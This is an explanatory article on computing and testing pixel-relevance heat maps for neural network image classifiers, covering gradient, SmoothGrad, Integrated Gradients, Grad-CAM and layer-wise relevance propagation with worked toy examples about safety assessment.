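# Pixel-relevance heat maps for neural networks: how to compute them, how to test them, and what they can prove about safety

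## What a pixel-relevance map is

A pixel-relevance map is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, that records how much each pixel mattered for one output of a neural network. Researchers usually draw the grid as a heat map, a coloured picture the size of the image, with the strongest colours on the pixels with the largest numbers. Each map belongs to one network, one image and one output, so two photographs of the same dog need separate maps. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted to find out which pixels contribute to a positive or negative classification, and by how much. They expected that a human expert could verify the classifier's decision by looking at the heat map.

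Many papers call a relevance map a saliency map. In the study of human vision, where the term is older, it means a picture of where people look first, and researchers test it against eye-tracker recordings. A relevance map is unrelated to gaze, since a network's output can depend on pixels that no person would look at. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the term for some of the first maps of deep image classifiers, and later papers kept it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists six other names, from "sensitivity map" to "feature contribution", and a reader cannot tell from the name which calculation produced the numbers.

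### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Krishna (2026) uses images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, turns these numbers into ten scores, one for each class. For each class, it multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a bias, a constant that does not depend on the image. Training sets the 30,720 weights and ten biases. A last step converts the class scores, also called logits, into probabilities that sum to 1.

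The lecture slides of Batra contain a case small enough to check by hand, an image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2:

| Pixel | Value | Dog weight | Adds to dog score | Cat weight | Adds to cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1.5 | 84.0 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.3 | 300.3 | −0.5 | −115.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.1 | 50.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Bias | | | 3.2 | | 1.1 |
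| Class score | | | 437.9 | | −96.8 |

The columns of products are already a relevance map. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* calls every decision of a linear model transparent because each input contributes only its weight times its value.

Deep networks are harder because they consist of many layers of such sums with simple nonlinear units in between. A very common unit is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Without nonlinear units, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. A pixel's effect can depend on the other pixels because they may make the sum inside a ReLU negative, in which case small changes to the sum leave the output at 0.

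The usual tool for this is the gradient, which lists the slope of an output with respect to each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, works through the function (x + y) · z at x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. The output is −12 and the slopes for x, y and z are −4, −4 and 3, so raising z by 0.01 moves the output to −11.97. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. It has no slope at exactly zero, where the function has a kink, and Nerrise follows the usual convention of using 0 there.

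Engineers train a network using the gradient of its error with respect to the weights. To make a relevance map, they hold the weights fixed and take the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that, close to a given image, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, and the gradient at that image gives each pixel's weight.

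### Sensitivity and attribution

A heat map can show either a pixel's sensitivity or its attribution, and readers easily confuse the two. Sensitivity is how fast the class score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Attribution is the share of the class score assigned to the pixel, or its share of the difference between that score and the score of a reference image. The two differ even in Batra's linear classifier. In the cat column, pixel 4 has the highest sensitivity, 2.0, but adds only 4.0 to the score, while pixel 2 has a quarter of that sensitivity in magnitude and subtracts 115.5.

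*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience, points out that sensitivity and attribution also have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and attribution in units of output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes a related point about a common kind of sensitivity map, which gives each pixel the square of its slope. Those squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the map divides the steepness of the score among the pixels but doesn't explain the score itself. For Batra's dog score of 437.9, the squares sum to 8.35, and the score can't be recovered from that sum.

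In photographs, the difference between attribution and sensitivity maps can show up as bright patches in unexpected places. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an attribution map for a picture correctly classified as a rooster puts the weight on the bird's red comb and wattle. A sensitivity map marks the pixels whose change would make the picture look more or less like a rooster to the network, and these can include irrelevant yellow flowers. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) found high sensitivity on the empty street in a photograph of a scooter. Both papers promote an attribution method, and both rely on a person's idea of what counts as evidence. If the training photographs mostly showed scooters on streets, the street may well have raised the scooter score, and a map that left it dark would be misleading.

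*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple example of how attribution differs from sensitivity. A function of one input rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the output is not sensitive to the input. But the output is still 1 higher than it was at x = 0, and only the input could have caused that difference, so the input's attribution must be 1.

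Sensitivity is the more useful quantity for some questions. An engineer who wants to know whether faint camera noise could shift the score needs slopes rather than shares. The two are also related. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes one family of attribution methods as accumulating sensitivity along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

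The geoscience comparison gives another example, F = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where F is 1. The slope is 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, so F is sensitive only to X₁ at that point. But the sine term is 0 and the cosine term is 1, so attributing the output by term assigns all of it to X₂. This attribution holds only if the absence of X₂ means deleting the cosine term. If absence means setting X₂ to zero, X₂ receives no attribution because it is already zero.

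### What has to be fixed before a map has a meaning

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They propose a ten-item reporting checklist whose first three items cover the choices made before any calculation: the output, the unit and display, and the baseline.

A pixel's relevance depends on which output is being explained. In Batra's image, pixel 2 adds 300.3 to the dog score and subtracts 115.5 from the cat score. It also matters whether the output is a class score or a probability, because a class's probability can rise just because another class's score fell. If two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. If the second score drops to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.88, although its own score hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used scores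 when they generated images to represent a class.

A map's unit may be a single pixel, a square patch, or a superpixel, which is a group of neighbouring pixels that a program has joined because they look alike. Sarpong and Commey warn against comparing maps with different units unless the grouping is stated. In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers with three slopes, so even a single-pixel map needs a rule for turning them into one score. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three slopes, ignoring sign.

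Attribution also requires a baseline, a reference image that represents missing pixels. Common choices are an all-black image, a blurred copy and the average of the training images. Many attribution methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the score of the image minus the score of the baseline. The products in Batra's table are complete with respect to a black image, whose dog score is the bias, 3.2, so they sum to 437.9 − 3.2 = 434.7. With a uniform grey baseline of value 100, the attributions become −66.0, 170.3, −159.6 and 0. Pixel 1 changes from evidence for a dog to evidence against one, although the classifier and the input image are the same.

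Both answers are correct. The first compares the image with a black one and the second with a grey one, which happens to have the higher dog score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits, the paper used an all-zero image because zero is the background value. Black is a poor choice for ordinary photographs because black pixels can be part of the object.

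An unexamined baseline can make a relevance map badly misleading, as the geoscience comparison shows. It used a network that classified images by whether square or circular frames covered more of the image. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the first layer's biases to keep every prediction the same. The frames then had the value 0, the same as the baseline, and several methods assigned no relevance to the body of the frames.

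*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows a common scheme for tissue images. It scales the relevance values to lie between −1 and 1, then shows evidence for the class in red and evidence against it in blue. Other maps show only magnitudes. A cat map of Batra's image drawn this way would be brightest at pixel 2, which is the strongest evidence against a cat. If every map is divided by its own largest value, a map of tiny values looks as vivid as a map of large ones, so readers can't compare the strength of two maps by eye.

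### Two networks with two pixels

Two networks are small enough to work out completely. Each has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and each has a single ReLU and a single class score:

AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

In AND the pixels have weights of 1 and the bias is −1. In OR the weights inside the ReLU are −1 and the bias is 1, and the network subtracts the result from 1. There are four black-and-white images:

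| Image (x₁, x₂) | Input to the ReLU in AND | AND score | Input to the ReLU in OR | OR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

AND needs both pixels to be white, and OR needs at least one. Shrikumar and colleagues used a network that behaves like OR to show a weakness in several ways of computing maps. The weakness appears when both inputs are 1, because setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output.

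Suppose that a score of 1 means "obstacle ahead" and that both networks correctly score the image (1, 1) as 1. If one pixel of the camera then dies and reads black, OR still scores 1, but AND drops to 0 and the vehicle gets no warning. If a pixel instead sticks at white when the scene is empty and black, OR reports an obstacle that is not there, while AND stays at 0. Which network is safer depends on which error does more harm, so a safety assessor has to know which of the two is in the vehicle. The assessor can't tell from the score on (1, 1), because it is the same for both.

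If an image has only two black-and-white pixels, the assessor can run all four possible images through the network and needs no map. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with 309 digits, so no one can run them all. A developer may instead offer heat maps of chosen images as evidence, with the bright pixels where a person would expect them. The assessor then has to decide whether a convincing map shows that the network is safe.

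## Computing a map from gradients

The quickest way to make a relevance map uses backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network. A single backward pass gives the slope of a class score with respect to every pixel, however large the image is. The plain gradient is the oldest method based on these slopes. Later methods correct some of its faults, but each adds a new choice or assumption.

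### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues define the relevance of pixel i as the size of its slope, where S is the class score:

Rᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

The program runs the image forward through the network and stores the input to every ReLU. It then sets the slope to 1 for the chosen class score and 0 for the others, and works backwards layer by layer. At each connection it multiplies by the weight. At each ReLU it passes the number on if the stored input was positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise. The numbers that arrive at the pixels are the slopes. The map takes one forward and one backward pass.

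In the AND network at (1, 1), the input to the ReLU is 1, so the ReLU passes both slopes and the map is (1, 1). In the OR network at the same point, the input is −1, so the ReLU blocks both slopes and the map is (0, 0).

The blank map correctly measures sensitivity but is wrong as an attribution, because OR scores 0 on a black image. This fault is called saturation. Once the score has risen and levelled off, the slope at the image no longer reflects the rise. Large networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tested Inception V4, a photograph classifier, on images brightened step by step from black to full strength. The score of the correct class rose in the early steps and then barely moved.

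Plain gradient maps still contain information about where objects are. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used them to enter a contest to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on image labels. They treated the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, and a colour-segmentation program filled in the rest. The method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to image labels. Some of the method's accuracy came from the segmentation program, since the maps often covered only the most distinctive part of an object.

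The picture also depends on how the program turns slopes into colours. A few pixels usually have far larger slopes than the rest, so almost everything else looks black if the colour scale runs up to the maximum. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile. They also found that dropping the sign gave clearer maps for photographs. A ball has negative slopes if it is dark on a bright background and positive slopes if it is white on a dark one, but it is evidence for a ball either way. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

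### Gradient times input

A simple way to turn sensitivity into attribution is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a linear classifier, this gives the products of weight and value in Batra's table. For a deep network, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method therefore uses an all-zero baseline, even though the user never chooses one.

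The estimate is good only if the slope stays the same down to zero, which it doesn't in AND. Gradient times input gives (1, 1) for the white image, which sums to 2, although the white image scores 1 and a black image scores 0. The surplus comes from the bias of −1 inside the ReLU, which the products leave out. For OR the slopes are 0, so the products are also 0 and multiplying by the input doesn't solve the saturation problem.

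The map can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues use a ReLU with a bias of −10, where an input just below 10 receives no relevance and an input just above 10 receives slightly more than 10. AND behaves the same way on two grey images that look identical. At (0.499, 0.499) the map is (0, 0), and at (0.501, 0.501) it is (0.501, 0.501), although the score rises only from 0 to 0.002.

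Multiplying the slopes by the image often makes a map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the map even if the slopes have none. And if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

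### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem meaningless to people. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed an image by a small amount in a random direction and tracked the gradient for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The gradient changed greatly, although the image looked the same throughout and the network kept classifying it correctly.

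Their remedy, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

Rᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂S(x + noiseₖ)/∂xᵢ

The user has to choose the number of copies and the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies. They got good results with noise whose standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, though the best level varied from image to image. With 50 copies, the map takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. The same averaging works with any other gradient method.

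The evidence that SmoothGrad improves maps is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no correct maps for comparison. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels that look like speckle might really matter to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would hide information a safety assessor needs.

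Sarpong and Commey state that if the slopes keep their signs, a SmoothGrad map estimates the gradient of a smoothed function, which gives each image the average score of its noisy copies. If the user drops the signs before averaging, as is common, the map is not the gradient of any smoothed function.

Smoothing also does not fix saturation. For OR at (1, 1) with 20% noise, a copy has non-zero slopes only if its two pixels sum to less than 1, which happens about once in 5,000 copies. Averaging fifty copies will therefore almost always give (0, 0) again. The noise also makes a white pixel brighter than white in half of the copies, which cannot happen in a real image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies such out-of-range samples as a separate source of noise, amounting to as much as 12.62% in SmoothGrad's maps, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

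### Integrated Gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* deals with saturation by measuring slopes on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. The method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x. It averages each pixel's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

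The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline and the image (1, 1), both pixels have the value α at every point on the line. The input to AND's ReLU is then 2α − 1, which is positive only in the second half. The input to OR's ReLU is 1 − 2α, which is positive only in the first half. Each pixel changes by 1 in total, so its relevance is:

AND: 1 · (∫ from 0 to ½ of 0 dα + ∫ from ½ to 1 of 1 dα) = 0.5

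OR: 1 · (∫ from 0 to ½ of 1 dα + ∫ from ½ to 1 of 0 dα) = 0.5

Both networks therefore have the same map, (0.5, 0.5), even though a single dead pixel would turn off AND's obstacle warning and leave OR's unchanged. The slopes differ along the line, because OR's score rises in the dark half and AND's in the bright half, but averaging removes this difference.

A more precise calculation would not help. In each network, the two pixels play the same role and the score rises from 0 to 1, so any method that treats the pixels alike and makes the attributions add up to the rise must give each pixel 0.5. The paper notes that it does not address interactions between inputs, but a later extension, Integrated Hessians, uses second derivatives to measure them.

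A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced images, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact answer. It recommends checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, and using more steps if they don't. Twenty steps are too few for OR, where the paper's formula gives each pixel 0.45 and a total of 0.9, an error of 10%. With 100 steps the total is 0.98. Sarpong and Commey observe that with a single step and a black baseline, Integrated Gradients is the same as gradient times input.

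*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves conditions under which four such methods are equivalent or approximate one another. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline always agree, and the choice between them matters only where the network is nonlinear.

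### The axioms and what they leave open

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies its method by properties that any attribution should have, because it found no experiment that could show whether a fault lay in the map or in the network.

One of these properties is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the two ends of the line. Integrated Gradients has this property because of the chain rule. At each point on the line, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of the score's slope with respect to that pixel times the pixel's total change. Integrating this rate along the line gives the difference in score, and integrating each pixel's term gives that pixel's attribution.

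Under the axiom of sensitivity, if the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and have different scores, that pixel must receive a non-zero value. The plain gradient breaks this rule whenever the score has levelled off. A complete method can't break it, because the whole difference in score must go to that one pixel.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks have the same maps if they give the same output for every input. For pixel values of 0 and above, OR could also be built as ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The wiring differs, but the scores and slopes along the line are the same, so Integrated Gradients again gives (0.5, 0.5). This property matters to an assessor because two training runs could produce the same function with different weights.

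Paths other than the straight line also satisfy these three axioms. Suppose the path first turns pixel 1 white and then pixel 2. AND's score rises only in the second step, so its map is (0, 1), while OR's rises in the first, so its map is (1, 0). Both maps are complete, and they now distinguish the networks, but they treat two equivalent pixels unequally. The paper proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats such pixels alike. Averaging over both orders would give each network (0.5, 0.5) again, so the maps would no longer distinguish them.

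### How the baseline changes the map

The axioms leave the choice of baseline to the user. These are the Integrated Gradients maps of the white image (1, 1) from four baselines:

| Baseline | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Pixel 2 dead (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| White (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Every map in the table is correct for its baseline. OR's map is blank with the grey baseline because the grey image already scores 1, so there is no difference to divide. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x₁ · x₂, whose map changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1) when the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

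The formula multiplies by the difference between image and baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel zero. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the black parts of a killer whale stayed dark in the map for this reason. This can hide the cause of a failure. If pixel 2 of the camera dies in front of an obstacle, AND receives (1, 0) and wrongly scores 0. The map is (0, 0) with a black baseline and (0, −1) with a white one, and only the second attributes the drop in score to the dead pixel.

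The same article examines several alternatives to a black baseline. One is the valid image farthest from the original. Every pixel then differs from its baseline, but the image hardly represents missing information because it contains a great deal of information about the original. A blurred copy is more natural, but pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when blurred, so the map favours edges and fine texture. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, and those pixels receive almost no relevance. Averaging the maps from many random baselines removes this effect but takes more computation, and the user must choose the distribution to draw from.

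The images along the path can also cause trouble, because few training photographs look like a very dim version of a street, and the network's slopes on such images may mean little. Sarpong and Commey describe two methods that use different paths. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts the path to the network's slopes, but no longer guarantees that equivalent pixels are treated equally.

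### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addresses a different problem with the finely detailed maps of the time. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly the same. Grad-CAM's maps are less detailed but differ clearly between classes.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. The responses of one filter at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Deeper feature maps have fewer cells and tend to respond to larger things, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and computes

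αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(p))

where Aₖ(p) is the value of feature map k in cell p and Z is the number of cells. The weight αₖ is the average slope of the class score over one feature map. The program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to 0. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The cost is one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

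In a 2016 object-location test with the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM's box for the top guess was wrong on 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. Removing negative totals helped because they often belong to other objects in the picture. But it also removes evidence against the class from the map, which is a drawback for a safety assessor.

Grad-CAM can saturate too. If the two pixels of the OR network were the two cells of a feature map, the output's average slope with respect to them at (1, 1) would be 0, so the feature map would get a weight of 0 and the heat map would be blank. For the AND network, the weight would be 1 and the heat map would be (1, 1).

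Averaging the slopes also loses information about location. Suppose a feature map has four cells, each with the value 1, and their slopes are 4, 0, 0 and 0. Making a small change to a cell's value affects the score only if it is the first cell, but the average slope is 1, so Grad-CAM marks all four cells equally. HiResCAM, a variant from 2020, multiplies slopes and values cell by cell before adding up the feature maps, which gives 4, 0, 0 and 0 here.

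### What enlarging the grid invents

For VGG-16, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so its 196 values must be enlarged to cover the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. If one cell has the value 1 and its neighbour 0, a pixel halfway between them gets 0.5. The soft, rounded outline that seems to follow an object comes from this averaging, not from any calculation on the network. Enlarging also places each cell's value over the matching patch of the image, although a deep cell usually depends on a much wider area.

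In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) measured how much this impairs localization on brain scans, using a classifier with 97.9% accuracy and a final grid of 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans, about as often as a point chosen at random. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate from the grid's geometry that a target has to cover about four cells before the last layer alone can locate it reliably.

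Their own method combines the last layer with an earlier one of 30 by 30 cells, where the average pituitary tumour covers 12.7 cells. It also gives each cell its own weight, instead of using one per feature map, and keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradients. The map's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 27.7% of the pituitary scans. Both changes were needed, because across all the tumour scans, adding the finer layer raised the hit rate by 17.5 percentage points when each cell had its own weight, but lowered it by 1.8 points in a comparison method with one weight per feature map. In ordinary photographs, the gain from the finer layer fell from 21 points for the smallest objects to 1 point for the largest.

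A map can fail such a test even when it correctly shows what the classifier used. Gliomas, another kind of brain tumour, have blurred margins and swelling around them, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use signs outside the marked tumour. An accurate map would then highlight areas outside the tumour too.

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) review 57 papers on Grad-CAM and its relatives in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, and describe several other ways to make finer maps. LayerCAM weights individual cells so that it can use earlier layers, and Poly-CAM combines early and late layers. Finer-CAM maps what makes a class score higher than a similar class, which helps when small marks distinguish the two. Eshghi and colleagues warn that higher resolution can amplify noise when a method does not target the class well. A finer map therefore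 needs separate evidence that its extra detail comes from the network.

### Which method for which question

*Saliency Maps* shows how much the methods can disagree on one image. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a dog with a book as a greyhound, with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. These maps can differ without any of them being wrong, because the methods measure different things. But a developer could pick the most reassuring map, so developers should first decide what question they want to answer and then choose the method that fits it.

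| Question | Method | Cost | State with the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a slight change to a pixel move the score? | Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Signs kept or dropped; rule for combining colours |
| Would it do so on average, over slightly noisy copies? | SmoothGrad | About 50 of each | Noise level; number of copies |
| How does the difference from a baseline's score divide among the pixels? | Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Baseline; steps; error in the total |
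| Roughly which region supported this class? | Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | Layer; size of the grid before enlargement |

Gradient times input takes little compute but has few other advantages for deep networks, because Integrated Gradients estimates the same division of the output among pixels without assuming that the gradient is constant.

For the obstacle detector, the plain gradient at the input (1, 1) distinguishes the two networks, since it is (1, 1) for AND and (0, 0) for OR. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline does not distinguish them. But the gradient only describes the effect of dimming a pixel slightly, and the assessor wants to know what happens when a pixel fails completely. Integrated Gradients gives the correct value for that pixel, 1 for AND and 0 for OR, if the baseline is the same image with the pixel dead. By completeness, this value is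 the intact image's score minus the damaged image's score, so the assessor can compute it with two forward passes and no gradients.

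## Computing a map by passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the neurons of the last hidden layer. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's inputs, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to compute what they called a pixel-wise decomposition of a classifier's output. LRP needs one forward and one backward pass and no baseline image, but the user has to choose a rule for dividing each neuron's relevance.

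### The basic rule

Suppose that neuron j adds up its inputs aᵢ, each multiplied by a weight wᵢⱼ, and a bias bⱼ. Input i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢ · wᵢⱼ, and the total, including the bias, is zⱼ. If the neuron has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives input i a share in proportion to its contribution:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Most inputs feed several neurons, and an input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. Neuron j's bias keeps the share (bⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ. When the biases' shares are counted, the total relevance is the same in every layer, a property called conservation. Conservation differs from completeness because the biases can keep part of the score, so the pixels' relevance alone may add up to more or less than the score.

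In the AND network at (1, 1), each pixel contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1, so the total is 1. The score is also 1, so each pixel receives a relevance of 1 and the bias receives −1.

In OR at (1, 1), the hidden ReLU is off and outputs 0, so the whole score of 1 comes from the output bias. The hidden unit therefore receives 0 relevance, and so do both pixels.

These maps match those from gradient times input, as the basic rule's maps always do in a ReLU network. When a ReLU is on, its output equals zⱼ, so the rule assigns each input a relevance equal to its value times its weight times Rⱼ / zⱼ. Backpropagation multiplies slopes by the same weights. The basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation as gradient times input.

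### Conservation does not fix what a map says

Both maps conserve relevance, since 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for AND and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for OR, but other maps do too. Bach and colleagues let the user redistribute a bias's share among the neuron's inputs. In AND, each pixel then receives half of the bias's −1, which leaves it with 0.5. In OR, the hidden unit receives the output bias's 1. The pixels contribute −1 each to that unit and its own bias contributes 1, for a total of −1, so the pixels receive 1 each and the bias −1. Splitting that −1 between the pixels leaves each with 0.5.

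The maps for the two obstacle detectors are now identical, as they were with Integrated Gradients from a black baseline. Whether a safety assessor would see a difference between the two networks therefore depends on the treatment of the bias.

Bach and colleagues warned that conservation does not guarantee a unique or meaningful map. As a counterexample, they divided a linear classifier's score in proportion to each contribution's absolute value. For Batra's cat score of −96.8, this gives the four pixels −8.1, −84.0, −1.7 and −2.9. Before rounding, these values add up to the score, but three of the four pixels raised it. For this reason, the 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy.

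### What the other rules suppress

The basic rule can produce huge numbers when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a total close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This dampens neurons that are barely on. For AND at (0.501, 0.501), setting ε to 0.1 reduces each pixel's relevance from 0.501 to about 0.01. ε absorbs the missing relevance, and a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance.

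The gamma rule strengthens positive weights before it divides the relevance. Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all inputs k:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, this is the basic rule. Larger values shift relevance towards inputs that increase the neuron's activation, which reduces speckle but also makes evidence against the class less visible.

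The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, dividing each by its own total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues wrote the formula with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so readers have to check which version a paper uses. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule discards all negative contributions. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reports that a non-zero β makes maps sparser, and that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

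The table gives the results for AND at (1, 1), with the bias treated as one more input:

| Rule | Pixels | Bias | What the rule suppresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 1) | −1 | Nothing |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.1 | (0.91, 0.91) | −0.91 | Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (0.83, 0.83) | −0.67 | Part of the negative contributions |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | All negative contributions |

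AND needs both pixels because of the negative bias, which the last rule leaves out when it assigns relevance. None of these rules changes OR's map, because the hidden unit still contributes 0.

The alpha-beta rule also breaks implementation invariance. The other wiring of OR is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (1, 1), its first unit contributes 2 to the output and its second contributes −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule assigns the whole score to the first unit, which passes 0.5 to each pixel. The original wiring gave (0, 0), so two networks that behave identically get different maps.

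### Why practice mixes rules

Using one rule throughout a deep network usually works badly. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), the basic rule usually gives a noisy map when applied to every layer, so users generally use it only in the upper layers, near the output.

Discarding negative contributions everywhere gives cleaner maps but can erase the difference between classes. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, summarise earlier work by Sixt and others that explains why. If every share is positive, each layer mixes the relevance further, and after enough layers the pattern hardly depends on where the relevance started. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron below it and 40% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on the left is split 60 to 40 after one layer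 and 50.4 to 49.6 after three. Relevance that starts entirely on the right is split 49.6 to 50.4 after three layers, so the maps of two classes would look the same.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) also found that LRP maps of deep convolutional networks did not discriminate between classes. It attributed the pattern to which ReLUs are active and which positions the pooling layers select, neither of which depends on the class being explained.

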